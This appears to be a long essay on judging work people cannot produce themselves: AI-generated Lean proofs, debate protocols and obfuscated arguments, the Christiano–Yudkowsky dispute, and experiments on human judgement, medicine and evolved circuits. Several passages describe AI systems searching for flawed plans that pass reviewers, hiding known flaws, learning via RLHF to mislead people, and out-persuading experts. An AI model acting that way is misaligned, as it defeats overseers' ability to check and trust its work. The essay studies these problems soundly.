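On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results.

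Human readers had to check the rest. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays that OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error and corrected fourteen others. A company representative said that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London notes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, that the three withdrawn papers had no Lean code.

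Buzzard thinks a Lean proof is good evidence only after someone has checked that the formal statement is the right one, that the code runs without errors, that it proves exactly that statement, and that it doesn't exploit a flaw in Lean. When he wrote in November, nobody had yet done these checks systematically for OpenAI's papers. Leech and colleagues had found in October that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

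It is easy to get a statement wrong. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, which can't be negative. A theorem about differences may therefore not mean what its author intended, and Lean will still certify it. But people who can't follow a proof can often check its statement, because a statement is usually much shorter. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are spread out, can be stated in one line of Lean.

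On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, volunteers declared full confidence in it in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The one-line statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that statement and not a variant, dozens of people ran the code, and several kernels accepted the proof.

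The statement is harder to check for the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory that physicists use every day makes sense mathematically. OpenAI claimed on 26 October to have proved the first half of what the problem requires. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how five physicists examined the claim and accepted it two weeks later. They checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in English. Their verdict rests on their knowledge of what the theory should mean, which a proof-checking kernel could not have provided.

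### Verified, faithful, important, understood

Even when Lean proves the right theorem, the paper that comes with the code may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that

*x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, because the expression equals (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1), but the faulty proof squared the wrong bracket. They asked the chatbot to put this argument into Lean. It returned a correct proof with the right factors, so the check succeeded and revealed nothing about the mistake.

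They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of these equations can break down after a finite time. In one step, the paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. In another step, the paper and the Lean code reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the paper's own proof is right. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two proofs.

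They also argue that no program could resolve every ambiguity in every mathematical text, since this is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Mathematicians can still compare one paper with its code, as they did themselves, though it was slow work.

A check also doesn't show that a theorem is important. Lean would accept a valid proof that 17 × 23 = 391 just as it would accept a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that OpenAI's proof is a "very important milestone" but is unlikely to change how physicists work. They already trusted the theory because its predictions agree well with experiments.

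Understanding a proof may take much longer than checking it. In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he presented a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains new ideas. The number theorist Dongryul Kim has had an easier time in his research since OpenAI announced a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem. But according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, he doesn't know whether anyone understands that proof, which has not yet passed a check.

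Mathematicians who only want to use the Riemann hypothesis as a step in their own proofs lose little by not understanding why it is true. Those who hoped its proof would help with other problems have to wait until someone can explain the proof. The sailor and the oceanographer with the same tide table differ in the same way, except that a tide table can become wrong if someone builds a barrage, while a theorem stays true.

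### Debate

Nobody can write most plans out in Lean, because they are about things like barrages. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way to extend interactive proofs to informal questions. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human who could not have answered the question decides which system won.

Suppose two systems debate whether a city should build a flood barrage. One says that the barrage would prevent more damage than it costs, and divides its damage estimate among ten districts. Its opponent disputes the figure for the harbour. The first system divides that figure among streets, and they continue until they disagree about the number of houses on one street, which the judge can count. If each claim splits into ten, there are a million claims six levels down, and the judge has to check only one. The hope is that a false conclusion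 must depend on some false claim lower down, as it did for the lying prover with his formulas, so an honest opponent can follow the falsehood down to a claim the judge can check.

However, the opponent has to know where the falsehood is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, in which one part of an argument is wrong but neither side can find out which. The paper's example, which it credits to a 2020 work by Barnes, is testing whether a number is prime. We can quickly show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384 by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 isn't prime.

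Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two enormous primes. He divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. His opponent knows from the remainder that he is wrong about one range, but no one knows a practical way to find out which. If she guesses, she has a one in ten chance of being right, and he can then divide the range she picked into ten more. After six rounds, her chance of having guessed right every time is one in a million. The judge sees her challenge one reasonable claim after another and fail. In this case the judge could calculate the remainder herself, but a question about a barrage may have no such shortcut.

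The 2025 protocol changes what the opponent has to do. One system, the *prover*, splits the question into parts. The other, the *estimator*, no longer has to find the false part and instead gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks a part and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. In the example, the estimator can say that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor. These probabilities are consistent with the number not being prime, and the prover can't exploit them because it doesn't know where the factor is either. The paper's argument is based on the idea that a prover with limited computing power cannot tell the true answers from random ones that fit the estimator's probabilities.

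The guarantee requires *stability*, which means roughly that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Suppose an argument has 1,000 independent steps, all of which must be right. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 37% chance. If each has a 99.99% chance, that rises to about 90%. The estimator is unlikely to be able to distinguish 99.9% from 99.99%, so the guarantee doesn't cover arguments of this kind. An honest prover needs an argument that is less sensitive to small errors, which may not exist for some true claims.

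The theory also assumes that training makes both systems debate well and that the judge gets the smallest claims right, although experiments have measured how often human judges err. Debate also still needs a specification, because the debaters may agree on how many houses the barrage would save and still disagree about whether that is worth losing a salt marsh. The judge then has to rely on her own opinion, which no smaller claim can show to be mistaken.

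### Whether judging a plan is easier than making it

Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, disagrees with Yudkowsky about how much such checks can achieve. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky argued that humans can't inspect the output of a much more capable system and tell whether its consequences will be good. The output takes effect through the real world, which we know only partly, and the system may use facts we don't know, as a strongly uncontainable agent does. He also claimed that no output is both powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI and simple enough for people to check before using it.

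Christiano replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. But he thinks Yudkowsky's claim about checking is probably wrong and certainly overconfident, because verifying good work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development.

Christiano seems right about plans whose results people can specify or quickly try out. A chemist who could never have invented a new battery can charge it a thousand times and measure how much energy it still holds. A programmer can test software that she couldn't have written. If such a product fails, the buyer has lost some time and money and can reject the next one. Critics, including AI systems, can make checking easier by pointing out a flaw that the buyer would have missed but can recognise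 once shown.

However, checking a plan can be easier than devising it and still take too long. If a plan would have taken people a thousand years to devise and takes them fifty to check, checking is twenty times easier, but it doesn't help a parliament that has to vote within a year.

The success of ordinary research is also weaker evidence when the planner is trying to pass the check. Suppose reviewers catch 99.9% of flawed plans. An engineer who submits a flawed plan by mistake has a one in a thousand chance of getting it approved. A system that can predict the reviewers' reactions, and that searches a million flawed plans for ones they would approve, should find about a thousand. Freivalds' customer doesn't have this problem, because no wrong table passes more than half of the possible lists and the supplier can't predict her tosses. Reviewers of ordinary plans know mainly how well they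 catch honest mistakes. If the planner knows of a flaw and doesn't mention it, the reviewers also face the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a system to report what it knows.

Yudkowsky therefore seems right about plans that people can carry out only once, whose worst effects would appear after people had committed to them, and whose author may have chosen them for how good they look. A plan to release a self-spreading genetic change into every mosquito in the world comes close to this, even if its author is honest. A biologist could test in a cage whether the change works, but not how it would affect all the animals that eat mosquitoes. Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that no plan is both powerful and checkable, doesn't follow from such cases. To establish it, someone would have to survey the powerful plans, including those that nobody has thought of.

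Christiano and Yudkowsky care most about AI safety research, which includes both work that people can check and work that they can't. If an AI system proposes a training method, people can check its theorems in Lean and repeat its experiments on today's models. They can't yet test whether the method would still work on a system far more capable than any that exists, and a model could behave well in every experiment whether or not it would. Christiano's view fits the theorems and experiments, while Yudkowsky's fits the prediction about the more capable system.

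## Experiments on people judging what they do not understand

Christiano and Yudkowsky use mostly general principles and examples to argue about how well people can judge work they could not have produced. Researchers have measured such judgements in a few settings, mostly on small tasks. The results give some idea of when people judge well and when they only think they do.

### Improving a wheel

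In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment in which French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, with a movable weight on each. Each student had five attempts at positioning the weights and learned the wheel's speed after each one. The next student in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds, and tried to do better. Fourteen chains of five students worked this way.

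The wheel speeds up faster if the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start if its centre of mass begins high. To test whether the students understood this, Derex and colleagues showed them ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would reach the bottom first.

The average speed on a student's last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour at the start of a chain to 146 at the end. This cut the wheel's finishing time from about 29 seconds to 25, and the fastest possible wheel would have taken about 23. But the average test score hardly changed, from 4.6 out of ten to 4.5, when random guessing would give about 3.3. The last students seemed to know no more than the first about why their wheels were better.

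In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Most of the theories were wrong or covered only one of the two factors, and students who inherited a theory about one factor mostly tried wheels that fitted it. Those who had read that the weights should be near the axle did better than others on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the centre of mass. Inheriting a partial theory seems to have kept students from noticing the other factor.

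Researchers in Lyon, led by François Osiurak, doubted that the students had learned nothing. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, they point out that the test offered "no difference" as an answer for every pair, though it was never right. Students who assumed that the three answers were right equally often would have chosen it for a third of the pairs, however much they knew. The team built its own wheel and wrote longer tests without that option, and this time understanding rose as the wheels got faster.

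In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the task in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. The wheels got faster again. Scores on the test with pairs of wheels were unrelated to speed, which is consistent with Derex and colleagues' account. But the written theories improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels after they had practised building them.

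The written theories are also an imperfect measure of understanding, because everyone except the first person in a chain had read a predecessor's theory and could have copied a correct sentence without understanding it. Together, the three experiments suggest that people learned something, but none of them shows that people needed a correct theory to make progress. Olivier Morin, a researcher who gave Scientific American an outside opinion for *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, noted that the students did not tinker at random. They avoided arrangements that were bad in both respects, so even a poor understanding narrowed the search.

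The students could make up for what they did not understand because each run took about half a minute and ended with a number, the goal never changed, and a slow wheel did almost no harm. A chain made only 25 attempts, but if each result had taken thirty years to appear, those attempts would have taken 750 years. The students also learned only about speed, so if the fastest wheels had slowly damaged the track, they would still have passed those wheels on with complete confidence.

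The students, like the sailor with her tide table, might have struggled if conditions had changed. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people often need to know why a technique works before they can adapt it.

### Predicting one's own feelings

A man wondering whether to move to a village has to imagine how he would feel there. In 1998, the psychologists Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and their colleagues reported six studies of how well people predict their feelings after events such as the end of a relationship, failure to get a permanent university post and an election defeat. People expected to feel bad for longer than they or others in the same position did. Psychologists call this tendency to overestimate the emotional effect of events the *impact bias*. Gilbert and Wilson explain it partly by *focalism*, the tendency to think about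 the event and forget everything else that will occupy us afterwards. People also underestimate how quickly they will get used to things.

In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued that researchers had made the error in people's predictions of their feelings look bigger than it is. Three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, they asked students how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. They analysed the answers of 394 who preferred either Obama or his opponent, John McCain. A few days after the election, half of the students rated how happy they felt in general, and the rest rated how happy they felt about the result.

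McCain's supporters had predicted that they would be unhappy. They later reported being much happier in general than they had predicted, but about as unhappy with the result as they had expected. Across both camps, the correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.89 for feelings about the election and 0.30 for feelings in general, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because people need little self-knowledge to predict that Obama's supporters would be more pleased by his victory than McCain's supporters would be. The average ratings are better evidence, and they also fit Levine and colleagues' argument.

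Levine and colleagues then asked 200 other students to imagine that their candidate had won the next election. Of those who predicted how happy they would feel "in general", at least three quarters said they had taken this to mean how happy they would feel about the election. Many people in earlier studies may therefore have predicted how they would feel about an event, then later reported how they felt in general.

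Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that Levine and colleagues had left out some studies and misclassified others when combining earlier results. In their answer, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine and colleagues defended those choices but agreed that people do overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood. In their new experiment, people who had read a summary of an article about a child's death predicted how bad the whole article would make them feel, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Readers who rated their feelings straight after the article averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different. Those who watched a neutral video for two minutes between the article and the rating averaged 2.93.

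Later findings are mixed. In *Be optimistic or be cautious*, two studies with 42 and 96 participants found that people overestimated how happy they would be when others accepted their offers and how bad they would feel about a negative outcome. But *"Worse than I anticipated" or "This isn't so bad"?* reports that students predicting their feelings about a task erred about equally in both directions. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* calls it "too simple" to conclude that people generally mispredict the intensity of their feelings.

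The dispute matters less for a decision such as moving to a village. The man will not spend most of his time there thinking about having moved, so he mainly needs to predict his general mood, and both sides agree that people tend to exaggerate how much an event will change it. General mood can differ greatly from feelings about an event. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people kept electronic diaries of their moods a few months before and a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their everyday moods were the same in both periods, but when the researchers asked about the attacks, the same people reported intense sadness and anger. Neither answer was a mistake, so someone judging an outcome by how people feel also has to decide which kind of feeling to use.

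These studies deal with ordinary events that people can imagine at least roughly. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* uses forecasting studies to criticise Paul's claim that people cannot imagine transformative experiences in the way a choice requires. It compares how accurately people forecast transformative and other experiences. However, such a comparison can include only experiences that people have already had, so it can't cover a sense that no one has had.

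### Asking a stranger

If people are poor at imagining their future moods, they might do better to ask someone who has already had the experience. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested this with five-minute speed dates. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes the procedure. Some women predicted how much they would enjoy meeting a man after seeing his photograph and a profile he had written. Others made the prediction after seeing only a rating from another woman who had already met him. After predicting but before the date, each woman also saw the information the other group had started with. The women who had predicted from the rating made errors about half as large.

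In a second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that they were told would be used to classify their personalities. Half of them read descriptions of three personality types and predicted how they would feel if they were assigned each one. The other half made a prediction knowing only how another student had felt after being assigned the worst type. Gilbert and colleagues then assigned every student the worst type, whose description said that such people's partners usually leave them for someone more suitable. The students who knew only the other student's reaction made prediction errors that were 63% smaller.

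Even after the method had worked for them, three quarters of the women thought that the photograph and profile would have given them a better prediction of the date they had just been on.

The speed-dating result comes from only 25 predictions, and a short profile gives a woman little basis for imagining the date. Every woman also knew the stranger's rating by the time she met the man, and it may have influenced her impression of him. If so, her enjoyment would have moved towards the rating and away from any prediction she had based on the profile, and the stranger's opinion would look accurate partly because it had affected the outcome. In the second experiment, most people probably reacted similarly to a description that insulted everyone, so one student's report would be a good guide to another's reaction.

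Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, found a similar benefit in five studies where participants predicted how a health condition would affect their happiness. Other people's reports improved the predictions, but participants gave them too little weight, especially if they also had a description of the condition. They imagined that they would react differently from everyone else. Changing the number of reports did not correct this.

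These results support the philosophers who told Paul that testimony can help a person choose a life she cannot imagine. Maya the violinist would probably learn more about life with a new sense by asking people who have it than by trying to imagine it. But a speed date lasts five minutes and does not change a woman's tastes. The experiments measured how well a report predicts enjoyment, so they do not show what a person should do if an experience would change what she enjoys.

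### Research ideas before and after the experiment

In an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, researchers rated ideas for research projects without knowing which came from experts and which from a large language model. They judged the model's ideas to be more novel. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si et al., 2025) then tested whether the model's ideas led to better research. In this study, 43 expert researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from a person or a model. Reviewers scored the finished projects, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with those for the original ideas.

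The AI ideas lost significantly more than the human ones on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a paper that traces how research projects develop, gives the average changes:

| Measure | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

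Reviewers first expected the AI ideas to be more effective, scoring them 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas. After the experiments, the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. Reviewers have to guess whether a proposed method will work until the project is finished and they can look at the results. When Si and colleagues counted each idea once, the final difference was not statistically significant. They therefore have good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

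The fall in the AI ideas' novelty score is odd, since carrying out an idea does not make it less original. A higher standard for finished work does not seem to explain the fall, because the same standard applied to the human ideas and their novelty score hardly moved. The reviewers seem to have found something impressive in the AI proposals that was missing from the finished work.

Selection may be part of the reason. The system in the earlier study generated 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Suppose a thousand ideas are equally good, and the ranker's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The top idea will look about 3.2 points better than it is because it had the luckiest error. Human reviewers would make the same mistake only if the same features impressed them, which seems plausible. People who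 propose only one or two ideas have much less chance to benefit from such luck. A city that asks an AI system for the best of a thousand flood plans should likewise expect the chosen plan to be somewhat worse than it looks.

The experiment shows that experts can change their minds about an idea once they see it tried. But it covered only 43 projects, and models have improved greatly since 2025. The final scores are also still opinions, since it can take years to find out whether other researchers will build on a result.

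In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used better-informed judges. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers to AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks on their own. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*, and chose it because ordinary peer reviewers are overworked and often disagree.

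The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Someone who checked only that the programs ran and the experiments finished would have judged the work a success. The original authors could recognize the lack of progress because they had spent a long time on the same problems. That experience might also have biased them towards their own approach, and two papers are too few to tell how much. A shadow evaluation also needs someone who has already worked on the question, so it can't be used to assess answers to questions on which nobody has made progress.

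### Learning from an explanation and being persuaded by it

When no such judge exists, people may have to ask a more capable system to explain itself. An encouraging example comes from AlphaZero, a program that became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) devised a way to extract concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond what human players knew. They taught these concepts to four top grandmasters using chess positions that illustrated them, and all four became better at solving the positions.

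This is some evidence that people can learn a concept even if no human has ever used it. But four successes can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The pupils were also among the best players in the world, and an average player might have learned nothing from the same positions. AlphaZero's strength at chess was already well established, so nobody had to take the quality of its ideas on trust.

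Other experiments are less encouraging. Developers often train language models to give answers that people rate highly. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that this training can teach a model to convince people even when it is wrong, so that approval rises without a matching rise in correctness. For comparison, they trained models on correctness, using the right answers to questions and automatic tests for computer programs. These models gave more correct answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the models had learned to give the right answer but not to explain it, and people often said they were unsure. The experiments used questions with known answers and programs that a computer could test, so they can't show how often the same thing happens when people review plans.

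*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experiments compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own topics, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000.

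The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been producing more information more quickly. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match it. A listener may therefore find a position more convincing because she has heard more in its favour, whether or not it is true. The experiments measured persuasion in written conversations, so they don't show whether the people persuaded held more accurate opinions afterwards, or whether a reviewer with weeks to check each claim would be as easy to persuade.

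A convincing explanation is evidence that a plan is good only if good plans convince people more often than bad plans do. Suppose that half of the plans a council receives are good, and that councillors find 80% of the good plans convincing and 40% of the bad ones. Two thirds of the plans that convince them will be good. If planners learn to make bad plans just as convincing, the share falls to one half, the same as among all the plans the council receives. If good plans come with poor explanations, like the correct answers in Wen and colleagues' comparison, the share could fall further. For example, if councillors found 50% of good plans and 80% of bad ones convincing, only about 38% of the convincing plans would be good. Debate protocols are meant to avoid this by rewarding a second system for exposing flaws in the first one's case.

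After their lessons, the grandmasters could solve positions, which is better evidence that they had learned something than if they had said the lessons made sense. A councillor can test herself in a similar way. If a planner has explained how a flood barrage affects the tides, she can use the explanation to predict the water levels at an existing barrage, then check the records. If she is badly wrong, either the explanation is faulty or she has not understood it. If she is right, she has some reason to trust the explanation for similar barrages, though not for effects she did not predict.

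### When nobody has the answer

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers had a way to tell who had judged well. Derex and colleagues could time the wheel, Gilbert and colleagues could ask the women after their dates, and Wen and colleagues had the correct answers. Hackenburg and colleagues did not need to know who was right, because they were measuring persuasion. Someone deciding whether a distant future would be good has no measurement or correct answer to check against, and may not live to hear from anyone who has experienced it.

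One could test judges on questions that have known answers and then rely on the best judges for other questions. But a panel that correctly judges 80% of research proposals whose results its members have not seen may do worse on proposals that nobody can test. A question has a known answer only if somebody managed to settle it, so the remaining questions are probably harder. The panel's members may also have become good judges by finding out when they were wrong, which they cannot do on questions that nobody can settle.

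## Technologies put to use before they were understood

With some technologies, people have had decades to find out whether they judged well, although nobody could explain how the thing worked.

### Anaesthesia

In October 1846, William Morton, a dentist in Boston, had a patient breathe ether while a surgeon cut a tumour from the patient's neck. Surgeons in London were using ether before the end of the year, though none of them knew how it worked. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently noticed that substances which dissolve well in oil tend to be strong anaesthetics. This suggested that anaesthetics act on the fats in nerve cell membranes. But in 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics can act directly on a protein when no fat is present. Most researchers now think anaesthetics work mainly by acting on proteins that control signals between nerve cells,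 though they still disagree about how this removes consciousness.

Surgeons could use ether without understanding it because they soon found out whether it had worked. When it had, the patient lay still and said on waking that she had felt nothing. If a patient groaned, the surgeon could give more. Everyone also knew what operations were like without ether, so they could compare the results.

Rare dangers took much longer to understand. In January 1848, fifteen-year-old Hannah Greener died within minutes of breathing chloroform for the removal of a toenail. Doctors argued for decades about whether the breathing or the heart failed first in such deaths. In 1911, Goodman Levy reported that *light* chloroform anaesthesia could cause a fatal heart rhythm in cats. If people react the same way, some doctors who gave a small dose for safety were increasing the danger, and they would have known this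 if they had understood the mechanism.

In the 1940s anaesthetists began to add curare, which paralyses the muscles, so they could no longer use movement to tell whether a patient was awake. Researchers can still test for awareness by tying a cuff round one forearm, which keeps the drug out of the hand, and asking the patient to squeeze. In a 2017 study by Robert Sanders and colleagues, 12 of 260 patients responded after the anaesthetist had put a breathing tube in place. Most people who respond like this remember nothing afterwards and would say the anaesthetic had worked perfectly. Part of what they paid for is therefore a credence quality, like the mechanic's repair.

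### Drugs without an explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for even longer, and nobody is sure why it works. Since 1962, American law has required manufacturers to show that a new drug is effective as well as safe, but not to explain how it works.

The philosopher Alex John London defended this attitude in 2019, in response to critics who thought hospitals should avoid programs whose diagnoses nobody can explain, even if simpler programs are less accurate. He argued that in medicine a carefully tested result deserves more trust than a plausible explanation. The critics, he said, were holding medicine to the standards of structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes, but doctors' theories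 are incomplete and often wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never reach the market, though each had a theory behind it. For decades, surgeons treating breast cancer removed as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

A test of a technology supports its use only under conditions like those of the test, and using the technology can change those conditions. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true in the hospital's records, because doctors had sent those patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital used the prediction to send such patients home, they would lose the care that had kept their death rate low.

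Other philosophers have argued that a less accurate program may sometimes help patients more if doctors can understand it. This case suggests why, since someone who could read the program's rules would notice the strange one about asthma. London's emphasis on testing suggests another remedy, which is to measure what happens to patients when doctors act on the program's advice, because predictions about past patients can't show that.

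### What a randomised trial needs

Researchers can use a *randomised trial* to evaluate a treatment that nobody can model. They use something like a coin toss to decide who gets the treatment and who gets an alternative, often a dummy pill called a placebo. If the groups are large, age, diet, genes and causes nobody has thought of will be spread about equally between them, so the researchers don't need the complete list of causes that a model would require.

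The people running a trial do have to agree beforehand on an *endpoint*, the result they will count, such as death within a year. They also have to keep the groups comparable, since the comparison fails if the sickest patients drop out of one group or doctors look after one group more attentively than the other. The trial has to last long enough for the effects to appear.

Judging a treatment can take more time than a trial allows. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone, diethylstilbestrol, to prevent miscarriages. A trial in Chicago found in 1953 that it did not prevent them, but a trial that ended at birth could not have detected the hormone's worst effect, which was cancer in some of the daughters years later. In 1971, Arthur Herbst and colleagues in Boston studied eight young women with a rare vaginal cancer and 32 similar women without it. The mothers of seven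 of the eight had taken the hormone during pregnancy, and none of the other 32 mothers had.

The choice of endpoint can also be wrong, and the best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have survived a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the wrong part of the heart, and those with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors widely prescribed them, assuming that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

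The CAST investigators first gave patients the drugs openly, and admitted to the main comparison only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80%. So the drugs had visibly worked, by the usual measure, for everybody in it. They then assigned 755 patients to go on taking a drug and 743 to take a placebo. In April 1989 they stopped this part of the trial early. Debra Echt and colleagues published the final figures in 1991, after patients had spent an average of ten months in the trial:

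| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm, including cardiac arrest | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3% of the patients on the drugs died, against 3.5% of those on the placebo. If the drugs had made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in ten thousand trials. The investigators went on testing a third drug, moricizine. In its first two weeks of use, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who didn't take it.

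A cardiologist could hardly have discovered this from her own practice. With 24 such patients, she would expect about two deaths on the drugs and one without them, and one extra death would not stand out among heart patients. Meanwhile, she would see on each patient's heart trace that the treatment appeared to be working.

Doctors later had a plausible explanation. The drugs slow electrical signals in the heart, and in damaged muscle this can let a signal circle round and start a fatal rhythm. The extra beats did predict death in untreated patients, but they may not have caused it, so suppressing them wouldn't necessarily prevent it. The trial's result applies to the use of the drug in particular patients, and doctors still prescribe flecainide for other rhythm problems in people whose hearts are otherwise sound.

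### An evolved circuit

Engineers sometimes deliberately make things they can't explain. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, describes a circuit designed by trial and error that distinguishes a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. Thompson used a corner of a reconfigurable chip, a 10-by-10 grid of small units whose functions and connections software can change. The circuit could use no clock and no outside parts. A signal crosses each unit in a few billionths of a second, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones vary, and many people thought the task impossible.

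A program represented the chip's settings as a string of 1,800 ones and zeros and started with fifty random strings. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored the circuit by how far its average output voltage differed between the two kinds of tone. Each new set of fifty consisted of the best string and the offspring of good ones, with a few random changes. Circuits that just copied the tone to the output could score points because of a quirk in the measurement, so Thompson adjusted the scoring to give them zero. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit seemed to work perfectly.

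Thompson then held as many units as he could at constant values and found that only 32 mattered. Several of those had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he interfered with them. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. Engineers would not have planned this, because they keep circuits manageable by preventing such interactions between parts.

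The circuit worked across the roughly 10°C range in which it had evolved, but faltered when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cool evening. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another hundred generations of evolution restored it. The design also did worse on a second chip of the same type.

Thompson and a colleague later found that the circuit responds to the length of each pulse in the tone. Its output settles within 200 billionths of a second of the pulse's end, but they could not detect any activity in the circuit during the pulse. A computer simulation of the circuit failed to do the task, and so did a copy made from separate chips. They could describe some of the circuit's behaviour but could not fully explain how it works.

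Thompson proposed scoring future circuits on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This should keep circuits from depending on one chip, to the extent that testers have thought of the conditions that matter. But a short test can't detect a circuit that will run normally for months and then suddenly change its behaviour, which engineers know can happen.

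### Detectors that nobody would have drawn

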